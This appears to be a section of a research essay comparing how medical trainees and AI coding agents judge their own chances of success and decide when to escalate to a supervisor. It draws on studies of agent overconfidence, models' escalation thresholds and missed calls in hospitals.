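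Residents in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* showed the same split between self-assessment and self-monitoring. They found the cases they got wrong more complex than the ones they got right, and put more effort into them. But their average confidence accounted for only 3% of the variation between residents in average accuracy. Their sense of difficulty also didn't clearly affect whether they wanted help. They wished to consult another resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of the cases they got right, a difference that could be due to chance.

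Fraundorf and colleagues explain why self-monitoring only partly works. People can't inspect the quality of their knowledge directly, so they infer it from cues such as how easily an answer comes to mind. These cues are often right but can mislead. When people in learning experiments predicted whether they would remember something on a later test, predictions made right after studying correlated with performance at 0.42, while delayed predictions correlated at 0.75. Material that someone has just read feels easier to remember than it will be later.

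### Asking agents for their chances

Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. It is harder for an agent to predict its own success, which depends on a long series of edits, commands and tests.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming jobs that change 107 lines of code on average. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, this reviewer could read the code but not run it. After the attempt, it also saw the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In another version of the post-attempt review, it was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

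| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | Average estimate after hunting for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All the averages are far too high. An agent that relied on Gemini's pre-task estimates would hardly ever call for help, unless an error were many times worse than a call.

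An operator can correct for a known constant bias, so resolution matters more here. Kaddour and colleagues measured resolution with AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The AUROC fell from 0.64 before the attempt to 0.55 after it for Claude, from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks the uncertainty is large (the range for GPT's 0.62 is 0.50 to 0.75), so the experiment doesn't prove that seeing the patch made the estimates worse. But none of the three models seemed to benefit from the extra information the reviewer had after the attempt.

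One task involved a new dark-mode setting for a web browser. Before the attempt, the reviewer estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on knowing the exact name of an option in other software. After reading the patch, the reviewer raised its estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch draws attention away from what made the task hard. For a similar reason, people may overrate their memory of something they have just studied.

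Looking for bugs brought the estimates closer to the truth, but more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, estimates fell by about the same amount on successful patches as on failed ones, so an operator could do as well by adjusting the ordinary estimates to fit past results. For Claude, they fell by 16 points on failed patches and 8 on successful ones, and for Gemini by 18 and 5. This suggests that the search found real problems, although neither difference was statistically significant.

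### Confidence in the middle of a task

An estimate made partway through is more useful for escalation than one made at the end, because the supervisor may still be able to save the work. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each task. Claude's average fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, and GPT's from 67% to 63% to 47%.

The estimates fell about as much on tasks that the agents went on to solve, and Claude's fell slightly more on those tasks, so the decline isn't good evidence of growing awareness of trouble. A rule that called for help when Claude's estimate dropped below 40% would trigger around the middle of most tasks, whether they were going well or badly. Gemini's estimates did become more informative, with their AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64, but at the last check they still averaged 67%, against a true success rate of 22%.

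In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked the working agent itself, after every tool call, how likely it was to complete the task. They tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and all ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, whereas Claude's estimates fell in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment.

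The two experiments used different Claude models and different tasks, which may explain some of this. The prompt's wording may also matter. Kaddour and colleagues asked the reviewer to consider whether the agent had found the root cause and showed signs of confusion, which invites doubt. An operator therefore can't assume that an estimate means the same thing under a new prompt, and would have to check estimates against results each time the prompt changed.

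Barkan and colleagues also found that the best moment to ask depends on the model. The Sonnet models quickly became more confident on tasks they would solve, so their AUROC rose early in the run. Their confidence then gradually rose on the other tasks too, and their AUROC fell below its starting point. Most of the OpenAI models improved as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than after the first step, and models trained to reason at length did no better than the rest.

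Experience of failure helps some models. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in sequence, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one, and let it see its earlier results. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates of its chance of success. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only a little but accepted far fewer contracts, until it took about half of them and made a profit. Seeing its failures made it more cautious in general but no better at picking out the contracts it could complete, which is closer to better calibration than to better resolution.

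It is unclear how agents compare with people at this, because neither study had human programmers predict their own success on the same tasks. Barkan and colleagues cite an experiment by Cash and colleagues, using trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures, in which language models told their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better.

### Signals that don't depend on asking

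Eva and Regehr's participants revealed their doubts by slowing down or putting a question off. Kaddour, Barkan and their colleagues asked models for a number, even in the middle of a task. That number may reflect a general rating of the model's ability more than self-monitoring, because a model learns how to talk about its ability largely from text that people and other models wrote, much of it before the model existed. When the model works on a bug, its computations depend on that bug, so they might show signs of difficulty even if the stated number stays high. This is a conjecture that neither experiment tested.

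The simplest such signs are in the agent's behaviour. It might keep returning to the same file or rerunning the same failing test. Anyone with the trajectory, the record of the agent's steps, can count these repetitions. But a hard task that is going well may also need several attempts, just as the exam candidates spent extra time on some questions they got right.

Token probabilities are another source, since a wide spread over the possible next tokens may indicate doubt. The usual measure of spread is entropy:

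H = −Σ p × log₂ p

If a model gives 97% to one file name and 3% to another, the entropy is about 0.19 bits, compared with 1 bit if it gives each 50%. Calculating entropy takes almost no compute, but the provider has to release the probabilities. Entropy also rises when a model is uncertain only about wording, so it may be high for a choice between "fix" and "repair" even when the model is certain about the bug. Averaging over a trajectory of thousands of tokens can hide a single uncertain choice that matters.

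An operator can also run the model several times on the same input and see how often the answers agree. This works with any model, even if the operator can see only its text. Two answers can agree in different words, so the operator needs to compare their meanings. Kuhn and colleagues' semantic entropy, which Kaddour and colleagues cite, accounts for shared meaning.

For agents, repeating whole tasks soon becomes expensive. At the prices in Sowietzki and colleagues' test, five runs of Gemini 3 Flash would cost about $55, more than the $46 for giving every bug to the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sampling only the next step is cheaper, but five samples may agree on a sensible next step in a plan that is already wrong. And an agent can't repeat an action such as sending an email to see what happens.

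A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states to predict whether a run will succeed or fail. A developer trains it on past runs labelled as successes or failures. Wang and colleagues' system for computer-using agents follows the same idea. A probe can detect signs of failure that don't appear in the model's output, and it adds little computation to a run. But it requires access to the model's internals and enough labelled runs, and it may stop working when the tasks change.

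The AUROC figures above apply only to stated confidence, which Kaddour, Barkan and their colleagues used throughout, so they don't show whether the other signals do better on long tasks. Token probabilities, repeated answers and probes can all work well on short questions but badly on an agent's work, where success may depend on one decision among fifty.

### Confident mistakes

Suppose an agent blames the wrong function for a bug because the bug report points to it. The agent rewrites the function cleanly and writes a test that passes. When asked how likely its fix is to be correct, it says 90%. The tokens naming the function had high probabilities because the report made that choice look obvious. In five fresh runs, the agent blames the same function for the same reason, and its hidden states look much like those from successful runs.

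No threshold helps in such a case, as Shaikh's simulation with disguised failures showed. Recalibration doesn't help either. If only 40% of the tasks that get an estimate of 90% succeed, an operator can relabel them all as 40%, but still can't tell which ones will succeed. A probe has a better chance because the labels it is trained on add information from outside the model, but it can't distinguish two runs whose hidden states are alike.

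Confident mistakes are common even among people who are right more often when they are confident. *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* asked about 200 anaesthesia residents 13 scored questions. The residents got 90.8% of their confident answers right and 63.3% of the others, and on average they were underconfident. But they were confident in about 31% of their wrong answers, and half of them gave at least one confident wrong answer. In Friedman's experiment, residents were confident in about 27% of their wrong diagnoses.

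The agents in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment did much worse than the residents. In an ordinary review after the attempt, they gave 72% of failed patches at least a 70% chance of success. An agent that called for help only when its estimate was below 70% would therefore have missed most of its failures. When the agents looked for bugs instead, the share fell to 45%. The tasks and scales differ too much for a close comparison, but such an agent would need an outside trigger more than a resident would.

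A second model can make the same mistake, and agreement between different models was poor evidence of success. For 87% of tasks, the three models agreed before the attempt on whether the agent would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. When they looked for bugs in finished patches, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct.

One failed patch for an online library catalogue added a missing identifier to the list of fields the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer saw a small, sensible change and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer also read the code that prepares the output, found that it would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

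## Why a subordinate with doubts may still not call

A reviewer that gives a patch a 25% chance of working has recognised that something is probably wrong, but this helps only if the reviewer then calls its supervisor. Whether it calls depends on its escalation threshold as well as its estimate. Two medical residents may each think they have a 60% chance of treating a patient correctly. If one calls a senior doctor when the chance is below 75% and the other when it is below 50%, only the first will call.

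A junior doctor's threshold for calling can be too low because calling has a downside for the doctor that it doesn't have for the hospital. Suppose an error is as bad as four calls, so the doctor should call when the chance of success is below 75%. If calling is also embarrassing, and the doctor minds the embarrassment as much as the call's ordinary downside, a call becomes half as bad as an error and the threshold falls to 50%. A doctor who correctly estimates a 60% chance of success then doesn't call, so better calibration wouldn't fix the problem.

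### What a call costs a junior doctor

Kennedy and colleagues, who described the forms of oversight on Canadian wards, also studied how trainees decide whether to call. For *Preserving Professional Credibility*, they added 36 long interviews to their 216 hours of observation. They showed interviewees video scenes to bring out influences people might not think to mention. The whole study had 124 participants, including 57 residents and 31 attendings.

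Trainees considered how important the clinical question was, whether it fell within their scope of practice, and whether the supervisor was available and approachable. They also considered their own skill, their desire for independence and the prospect of being evaluated. Any sensible rule for when to call would include some of these factors. Errors on important questions do more harm, and a call interrupts a busy supervisor's other work. But an unfriendly supervisor or an upcoming evaluation doesn't make it any safer for the patient if the trainee acts alone.

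Trainees believed that asking too often, or about the wrong things, threatened their credibility, so they built a case for the importance of a request, made a plan before asking, waited for a good moment and chose whom to ask. Some of this gives the supervisor a clearer question. But a resident who waits for a good moment may call too late, and the easiest colleague to ask isn't always the one most able to help.

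*It's a Cultural Expectation*, a companion study, examines why trainees feel pressure to work independently. Participants traced the pressure partly to trainees' wish to count as real doctors, whom they saw as autonomous high achievers. Heavy workloads and constant evaluation added to the pressure. The researchers suggest involving trainees when supervisors themselves ask for help, so that trainees see that independent doctors do this too.

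In 2006, 42 residents at the University of Chicago, interviewed soon after a night on call, described 18 incidents in which they had been unsure what to do. They usually started with colleagues and the medical literature, then tried senior residents, then specialists in training, and left the attending until last. They put off calling the attending because they feared losing autonomy, revealing gaps in their knowledge and "being a bother". In at least ten of the incidents, the patient suffered a delay or a complication, and two patients died after cardiac arrests. Residents chose which incidents to recall, so these figures can't give a rate of harm, but the incidents show that a resident can ask for help several times and still call the attending late.

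For *Asking for senior intervention*, Stewart (2006) interviewed doctors in northern England in their first year after qualifying, 32 in one round and 21 in another. They knew that within a year they would be supervising the next group, so they felt they had to stretch themselves. They had little guidance on when to call and made up their own rules. One doctor spoke to someone whenever he or she had to think twice about a problem, and another never did anything for the first time without supervision.

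The senior's manner mattered to some of them. One admitted to being slower to call a senior who was unpleasant or indecisive, partly because involving an indecisive senior could make things worse. That can be a sound reason not to call, since a supervisor who is unlikely to help isn't worth much delay. Another doctor might hesitate to call an unfamiliar senior but expected to call anyway. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a review of research on how trainee doctors learn, similarly suggests that an intolerant supervisor may put trainees off only when the need to call isn't clear-cut. A resident with doubts is often in that position, so this is only partly reassuring.

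Concern about reputation can also lead to unneeded calls. The doctors in Stewart's interviews knew that a senior might ask the next morning why nobody had called. One doctor always consulted a senior when a patient seemed likely to complain, whatever the clinical need.

Stewart's later article, *To call or not to call* (2008), concludes that no fixed instruction could have covered all the situations these doctors faced. That is a good argument against relying on a rule for everything. But in the thesis, Stewart also found some cases in which every doctor would call and others in which none would. Personality made a difference mainly in the borderline cases, so a rule could at least cover the clear ones.

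### What "page me if you need me" conveys

Attendings often want more calls than they get. Loo, Puri and colleagues gave six written cases to 79 residents and 35 attendings at one internal medicine programme in California (*Page Me if You Need Me*, 2012). In one case, a patient had a pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung, after a procedure to drain fluid from the chest. The patient needed a chest tube but was otherwise stable. Only 31% of residents would have told the attending, while 85% of attendings would have wanted to know.

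Some of these gaps arise when the resident has no doubts to share. A resident who can manage a chest tube, for example, may see no need for help, even though the attending wants to hear about the complication. In another case, the resident does have doubts, suspecting that a patient with persistent nausea has heart trouble when the emergency doctor wants to admit the patient to an ordinary ward. Here 67% of residents would have told the attending about their concerns first, and 97% of attendings would have wanted them to.

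Loo and colleagues also collected nine things that attendings commonly said before leaving for the night. Residents rated how likely they would be to call after each one, from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and attendings guessed how likely residents would be to call. These are six of the nine:

| What the attending says on leaving | Residents' average rating | Attendings' average guess |
|---|---|---|
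| Asks for a call about every admission or change of status | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Gives three phone numbers and mentions being a light sleeper | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Offers to help at any time | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| "Page me if you need me" | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Gives a phone number but mentions a dinner party | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Mentions usually sleeping from 10 pm to 6 am | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Attendings, like residents, don't expect "page me if you need me" to produce many calls, so residents haven't misunderstood it. Compared with that phrase, only a request to hear about every admission or change of status made a statistically significant difference. "If you need me" leaves the decision to the resident, who must acknowledge needing help in order to call, whereas calling is part of the job when the attending has asked to hear about every admission.

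These are questionnaire answers, and residents may behave differently during a night shift. The survey also took place in August, early in the training year, and residents' answers might change as they gain experience.

### When an alarm has already gone off

Early warning scores make it easier for hospital staff to recognise when a patient is in trouble. Staff record vital signs such as heart rate and breathing rate, and each abnormal value adds points. When the total is high enough, a protocol specifies whom to call. If staff failed to call only because they didn't recognise trouble, they would call whenever the protocol required it.

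*Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 18 studies from seven countries, mostly of nurses. The studies used interviews, focus groups and observation, with 599 participants in all. Eight studies reported staff shortages, and eight reported problems with hierarchy, such as a ward doctor scolding a nurse for bringing in outsiders to see "my patient". Eight described rude or dismissive behaviour by rapid response teams, the specialists who answer calls for help. Seven reported fear of a reprimand or of looking stupid.

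But some staff didn't call because they disagreed with the score. Eight studies mentioned patients whose usual readings fall outside the normal range, such as people with chronic lung disease. A nurse who ignores the alarm for such a patient has judged, perhaps rightly, that the patient doesn't need help, and so has no doubt to hide. Five studies reported staff who were too confident in their own judgement. So when staff don't call after an alarm, they may still have failed to recognise that the patient needed help.

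Scores also made calling easier. In nine studies, staff treated a high score as a "licence to escalate", which let them go to someone senior without first asking permission. One participant said that anyone who ignored the score had no defence if something went wrong, but "once you call you're protected". An outside trigger can therefore help a subordinate who already has doubts by giving them a reason to call that doesn't require admitting weakness.

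These counts show how many studies mentioned a reason, not how many people acted on it. When 351 nurses at a 400-bed teaching hospital answered a questionnaire, only 2% said they held back from calling the emergency team because they feared criticism of their care, and 10% because they feared being told the patient wasn't ill enough. Fear may be rarer than the interviews suggest, or nurses may be reluctant to admit to it on a form.

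For *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting* (2019), Ede, Jeffs and colleagues watched staff for 55 hours on 12 wards run by one English hospital trust. Nurses often combined the score with their own judgement. On one ward, the two sickest patients had bleeding in the oesophagus but stable vital signs, so their scores triggered nothing, though staff still worried about them. Elsewhere, nurses explained away abnormal readings as usual for the patient.

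Staff also often failed to call again when a patient stayed at the same abnormal level. Ede and colleagues thought this was more of a problem than recognizing trouble in the first place. An earlier call can make a continuing problem seem dealt with, even if the patient isn't getting better.

Sometimes staff called and got no help. At 11 one night, a patient's oxygen level dropped. The junior doctor on call told the caller to ring intensive care, intensive care said to ring the ear, nose and throat team, and that team didn't answer. On another ward, a doctor stormed off during a tense exchange with the nurses. The observer noted that someone without much confidence would find it hard to bring a problem to a doctor like that.

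Interviews and observation are good ways to discover why people don't call, but they don't show well how much each reason matters. People may give a more respectable reason than the real one, or may not know the real one. Interviews about hesitation also leave out missed calls by doctors who never noticed a problem. An observer can see a nurse decide not to call but can't tell whether a call would have helped. To measure how much fear or a supervisor's approachability matters, researchers would have to change one of them while keeping the patient and the doctor's beliefs the same.

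### Separating a model's belief from its threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, on decisions that people had already made. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model saw its own answer and had to choose between acting on it and escalating to a person.

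In most runs, the model also received an accuracy signal. This was a sentence giving a simple rule and how often it held, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied this figure to see how a model's escalations changed with its apparent chance of being right. They fitted a straight line to the results to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they called its implicit threshold.

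The last column below uses the threshold formula in reverse. It shows how many calls avoiding one error would have to be worth for each threshold to be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 calls |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 calls |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 calls |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 calls |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 calls |
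| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 calls |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. No penalty for errors, however large, could justify that. But a straight line is a crude summary, because several models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose.

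A model's size doesn't predict how readily it escalates. The larger Qwen model's threshold is 25 points higher than the smaller one's, but in the GPT-5 family the smaller model's threshold is 38 points higher. An operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini to get a more capable executor would also get one that escalates far less, even with the same instructions.

None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because nobody had told the models how to weigh calls against errors, so each applied its own weighting. The kind of question also seems to matter. In a side test, six of the models predicted whom people would want a self-driving car to save in a crash, and escalated between 68% and 98% of the time even with the signal. Qwen3.5-9B was right in 61% of these cases, above its usual threshold of 56%, yet it escalated 68% of them. The odds alone don't explain this. How important the question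 seems may also affect the decision, as it would for a trainee.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated what the models believed about their own accuracy by comparing how often they escalated with and without the signal. If a model escalates 30% of loan decisions without a signal, and the same share when a signal puts its accuracy at 85%, they infer that it believes it is right about 85% of the time. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The method assumes that removing the signal changes only the model's belief about its accuracy. If a model also becomes more cautious without the signal, the method will underestimate its confidence.

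A model's confidence was a poor predictor of its threshold, the confidence level below which it escalated. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate of its own accuracy, at 97%, but also one of the highest thresholds. GPT-5-mini had one of the lowest thresholds, although its average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%. Its estimates were much less accurate on individual tasks, up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. An operator who looks only at how often a model escalates could easily miss both overconfidence and a high threshold, because their effects partly cancel out.

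### Stating the costs and training the decision

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that an error cost four times as much as a call, so a model should call when its chance of being right is below 75%. They also tested giving the models more room to reason before deciding. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating, with the accuracy signal present throughout.

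| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The low baseline scores are partly unfair to the models, which couldn't have known the costs. Qwen hardly improved even when it knew them, which is more telling. It had both numbers it needed but didn't combine them without reasoning first. Reasoning without knowing the costs didn't help Qwen either, as its predictions improved but it escalated less. The runs with more reasoning used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, so their figures are less certain.

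Training worked better than prompting. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on a small set of examples that each worked through the same calculation. If an error counts as much as four calls and the signal gives an accuracy of 70%, the error rate is 30% and acting has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 calls. That is more than one call, so the model should escalate. At 80%, the penalty is 0.8 calls, so it should act.

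The training examples covered hotels, loans and toxic comments, with errors costing 2 to 50 times as much as calls. After training, the model made the right choice almost every time. It also scored 100% on the film decisions, which weren't among the examples, and kept its accuracy when the researchers described the costs differently.

Without the accuracy signal, the trained model's score fell to 84.7% on hotels and 84.0% on loans. It still calculated correctly, but it had no accuracy figure to use, so it made one up. These figures were usually between 75% and 85% and tended to be too high.

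Suppose the model's true chance of being right is 65%, but it invents a figure of 80%. Both figures lead to the right choice if an error is twice as bad as a call, when the model should act, or 50 times as bad, when it should escalate. But if an error is four times as bad, the expected loss from acting is equivalent to 1.4 calls under the true figure and 0.8 under the invented one, so the model acts when it should escalate. At that ratio, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time, not much better than chance. Its overall score of 84% is higher because it includes many cases in which almost any estimate would lead to the right choice.

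Fine-tuning had corrected how the model acted on its estimates of success, but not the estimates themselves. Gemini 3 Pro also overestimated its success in Kaddour and colleagues' tests, where it solved 22% of the tasks but afterwards put its chance of success at 77% on average. If the trained rule penalizes an error four times as heavily as a call, then at an estimate of 77% the expected penalty for carrying on is 0.92 times that of a call, so the agent would carry on. At 22%, it is 3.12 times that of a call, so the agent would call.

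An executor repairing a bug doesn't normally receive a reliable estimate of its chances. An operator could supply a rough one from past runs, such as the share of similar bugs the executor had repaired, but that would correct only the executor's general overconfidence. The experiments also used single yes-or-no decisions, with the option to escalate spelled out each time. They don't show whether a trained model would escalate unprompted fifty steps into a task.

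### What stands in for reputation

Training can discourage a model from admitting doubt, much as an evaluation discourages a resident. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing always scores at least as well on average as admitting ignorance.

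Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and both know the answers to 60. One says "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses and gets four of them right, so it scores 64 but gives 36 wrong answers. A developer who chooses by score will prefer the model that guesses. According to Kalai and colleagues, most leading tests are scored this way, and developers optimise models to do well on them. People learn outside school that admitting uncertainty can be useful, but models are always judged by tests like these.

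Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to change how they score uncertainty, because they don't think a few extra honesty tests could outweigh all the others. A penalty for wrong answers would discourage low-confidence guesses. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, a guess with probability p of being right is worth p − 3 × (1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. The threshold is the same for an agent deciding whether to call its supervisor when an error is as bad as four calls.

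*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists SWE-bench among the tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It also describes a pressure closer to a resident's worry about looking weak. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hesitant one, so a model can learn to sound sure whether or not it is right.

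Asking for help differs from saying "I don't know" because the task can continue afterward. But if nobody is available to help during training, an agent that stops to ask scores zero, just as if it had left the answer blank, while one that submits a doubtful patch might pass. An agent trained only in such settings would have no reason to learn to ask, which may be part of why executors tend to underuse an advisor tool.

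All-or-nothing grading rewards asking for help if a supervisor is available during training and calls carry no penalty. Asking raises the expected score by 0.25 for an executor with a 55% chance of success alone and an 80% chance with advice. The executor would also gain by asking when advice raised its chance only from 95% to 96%, so it would learn to make unneeded calls. If each call deducts 0.1 points, asking raises the expected score only when advice improves the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. All-or-nothing grading can therefore produce too few calls or too many, depending on whether help was available in training and how heavily calls were penalized.

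Six of the eight models in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's results had thresholds above 80%, which also counts against a simple version of the argument. If grading had taught models never to give up a chance to answer, all eight should have had low thresholds. Yet when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

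Some of the difference may come from how the models were given the choice. DeepSeek-V3 had to decide whether to answer while it was answering, much as an executor has to decide whether to call while it is working. The eight models made a prediction first and were then asked separately whether to act or escalate. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but an operator could test it by running the same executor on the same tasks with and without a regular prompt to choose between continuing and calling.

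## How often calls are missed or late, and what follows

A subordinate may fail to call because it doesn't notice trouble, or because it notices but holds back. Either way, a missed call leaves little trace unless the case ends badly, which is one reason researchers have studied malpractice insurers' files.

### What malpractice claims show

*Medical Errors Involving Trainees* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) used a review of 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. Doctors read the files and judged that an error had harmed the patient in 889 cases. In 240 of those, a trainee had played at least a moderately important part. A third of the patients in those 240 cases died.

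The reviewers also recorded what had contributed to each error, often choosing several factors:

| Contributing factor | Errors involving trainees | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Error in judgement | 72% | 69% |
| Any teamwork problem | 70% | 29% |
| Lack of technical competence or knowledge | 58% | 42% |
| Lack of supervision | 54% | 7% |
| Handoff problem | 19% | 13% |
| Unclear lines of responsibility | 14% | 8% |

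Errors in judgement were about equally common among trainees and fully qualified doctors, but lack of supervision was far more common among trainees. Some of that difference is inevitable, because most fully qualified doctors have no supervisor who could fail to supervise them.

Lack of supervision could also mean several things: that a resident never phoned, that an attending didn't come when phoned, or that an attending should have checked on the patient unprompted. In 82% of these cases, the reviewers pointed to the attending's failure to supervise. So we can't tell from the claims what share of even the harmful errors involved a missed call.

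These cases are more useful for showing how harm comes about. Errors involving trainees averaged 3.9 contributing factors, compared with 2.7 for other errors. In one case, a resident failed to recognise a high-risk pregnancy, and the baby's heart rate was inadequately monitored. A doctor who thinks a pregnancy is ordinary has less reason to watch it closely or phone anyone. Diagnosis was the main task in 48% of the cases that involved a lack of competence or knowledge, and a resident who has missed a diagnosis may not know there is a reason to call.

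Claims can't show how risky it is to go without supervision, because they leave out the shifts on which nothing went wrong, and so can't be used to work out how often supervision was lacking overall. If it was lacking on half of all trainees' shifts, finding it lacking in 54% of harmful errors would be unremarkable. If it was lacking on only 10% of shifts, the same 54% would mean that harm was about ten times as likely on those shifts as on other shifts.

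The reviewers also knew how each case had ended. If a patient died after a night without a phone call, not calling looks like a mistake, though it might have looked like good independent work had the patient recovered. Only a small and unusual share of errors leads to a claim. Singh and colleagues point out that severe injuries are overrepresented among claims, and that communication failures may be too.

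*An Examination of Medical Malpractice Claims Involving Physician Trainees* used claims closed between 2012 and 2016 to compare cases in which trainees were directly involved in the harm with other cases from the same hospitals. The comparison helps show what is distinctive about trainees' cases, but both groups consist only of claims.

### Patients who met the criteria for a call

There are better counts of missed calls from hospital wards. Many hospitals have an emergency team that ward staff should call when a patient meets set criteria, such as very low blood pressure. Researchers refer to spotting the patient and calling the team as the afferent limb of this system. Afferent limb failure means that a patient's records show the criteria were met, but nobody called the team before a serious event such as a cardiac arrest. Many studies also count late calls.

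*Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) reviewed 31 studies published between 1995 and 2017. Nine of them reported that calls were missed or delayed for 21.4% to 57% of patients with documented criteria for a call. The delays ranged from 15 minutes to 24 hours.

The range is wide partly because the studies counted different things. Trinkle and Flabouris found afferent limb failure in 22.8% of patients who had suffered an adverse event. Boniatti and colleagues found that 21.4% of calls came late, a figure that can't include patients nobody called about. In MERIT, a large trial of emergency teams, only 30% of the patients who met the criteria before admission to intensive care had a recorded call. But some patients first met the criteria less than 15 minutes before the event, which left staff little time to call.

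All these figures depend on staff or machines measuring the patient. Most of the studies that checked found that staff recorded breathing rates only 14% to 17% of the time, and a patient with no recorded breathing rate can't be counted as meeting a breathing criterion. Closer monitoring can therefore make a ward look worse. In one study, afferent limb failure occurred in 81% of patients with automated monitoring and 53% of those with traditional monitoring. A likely explanation is that the machines recorded trouble that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

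Automatic alerts provide less direct evidence of missed calls. *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records* (2021) found that emergency team activations on one university hospital's surgical wards rose from 14.4 to 26.3 per 1,000 admissions after alerts began. The patients' average warning score also rose, from 2.5 to 3.6, so the extra calls don't seem to have been for milder cases. Staff had probably been missing many patients who met the criteria. But hospital deaths were similar in the two periods, so it isn't clear how many of the extra calls helped.

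When staff in one of Difonzo's studies explained why they hadn't called, 51.8% said they believed the situation was under control, and 14% said their own experience made a call unnecessary. Senior staff didn't always call early either. In Boniatti and colleagues' study, doctors were late with 29.2% of their calls and nurses with 17.6%.

### Late calls and deaths

Patients die more often after late calls. Four of the studies in Difonzo's review, by Barwise, Boniatti, Gupta and Trinkle and their colleagues, reported these death rates:

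| Study | After a late or missed call | After a timely call | Deaths counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barwise and colleagues | 15% | 8% | In hospital |
| Gupta and colleagues | 34.7% | 21.2% | In hospital |
| Trinkle and Flabouris | 52.5% | 31.9% | In hospital |
| Boniatti and colleagues | 61.8% | 41.9% | Within 30 days |

The pattern is consistent, but it doesn't show how many deaths earlier calls would have prevented. In another of the studies, patients who reached intensive care after a late alert had higher severity scores than the rest. The delay may have made them sicker, or they may have been sicker from the start. To find out which, researchers would need to compare patients who were equally ill when they first met the criteria. Adjusting instead for how ill patients were on reaching intensive care could hide some of the harm the delay did.

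Barwise and colleagues' figures suggest how much such differences matter. Death rates of 15% and 8% give an odds ratio of about 2.0, but the reported ratio was 1.6, presumably because it adjusts for other differences between the patients.

Patients who recover before anyone calls are also never counted as late calls. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 patients have just met the criteria. Whatever staff do, 40 patients in each group will recover within a few hours and 18 of the other 60 will die. Staff call the team at once for everyone in the first group, so 18% of the patients with timely calls die. In the second group, they wait a few hours and call only for the 60 who are still ill, so 30% of the patients with late calls die. The gap is almost as large as the one Gupta and colleagues found, even though the delay harmed nobody.

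Delay very probably harms some patients, since many emergencies get harder to treat with time. But the differences in the table probably overstate that harm. Trials avoid this problem by comparing all the patients in hospitals with and without emergency teams.

### Questions that agents don't ask

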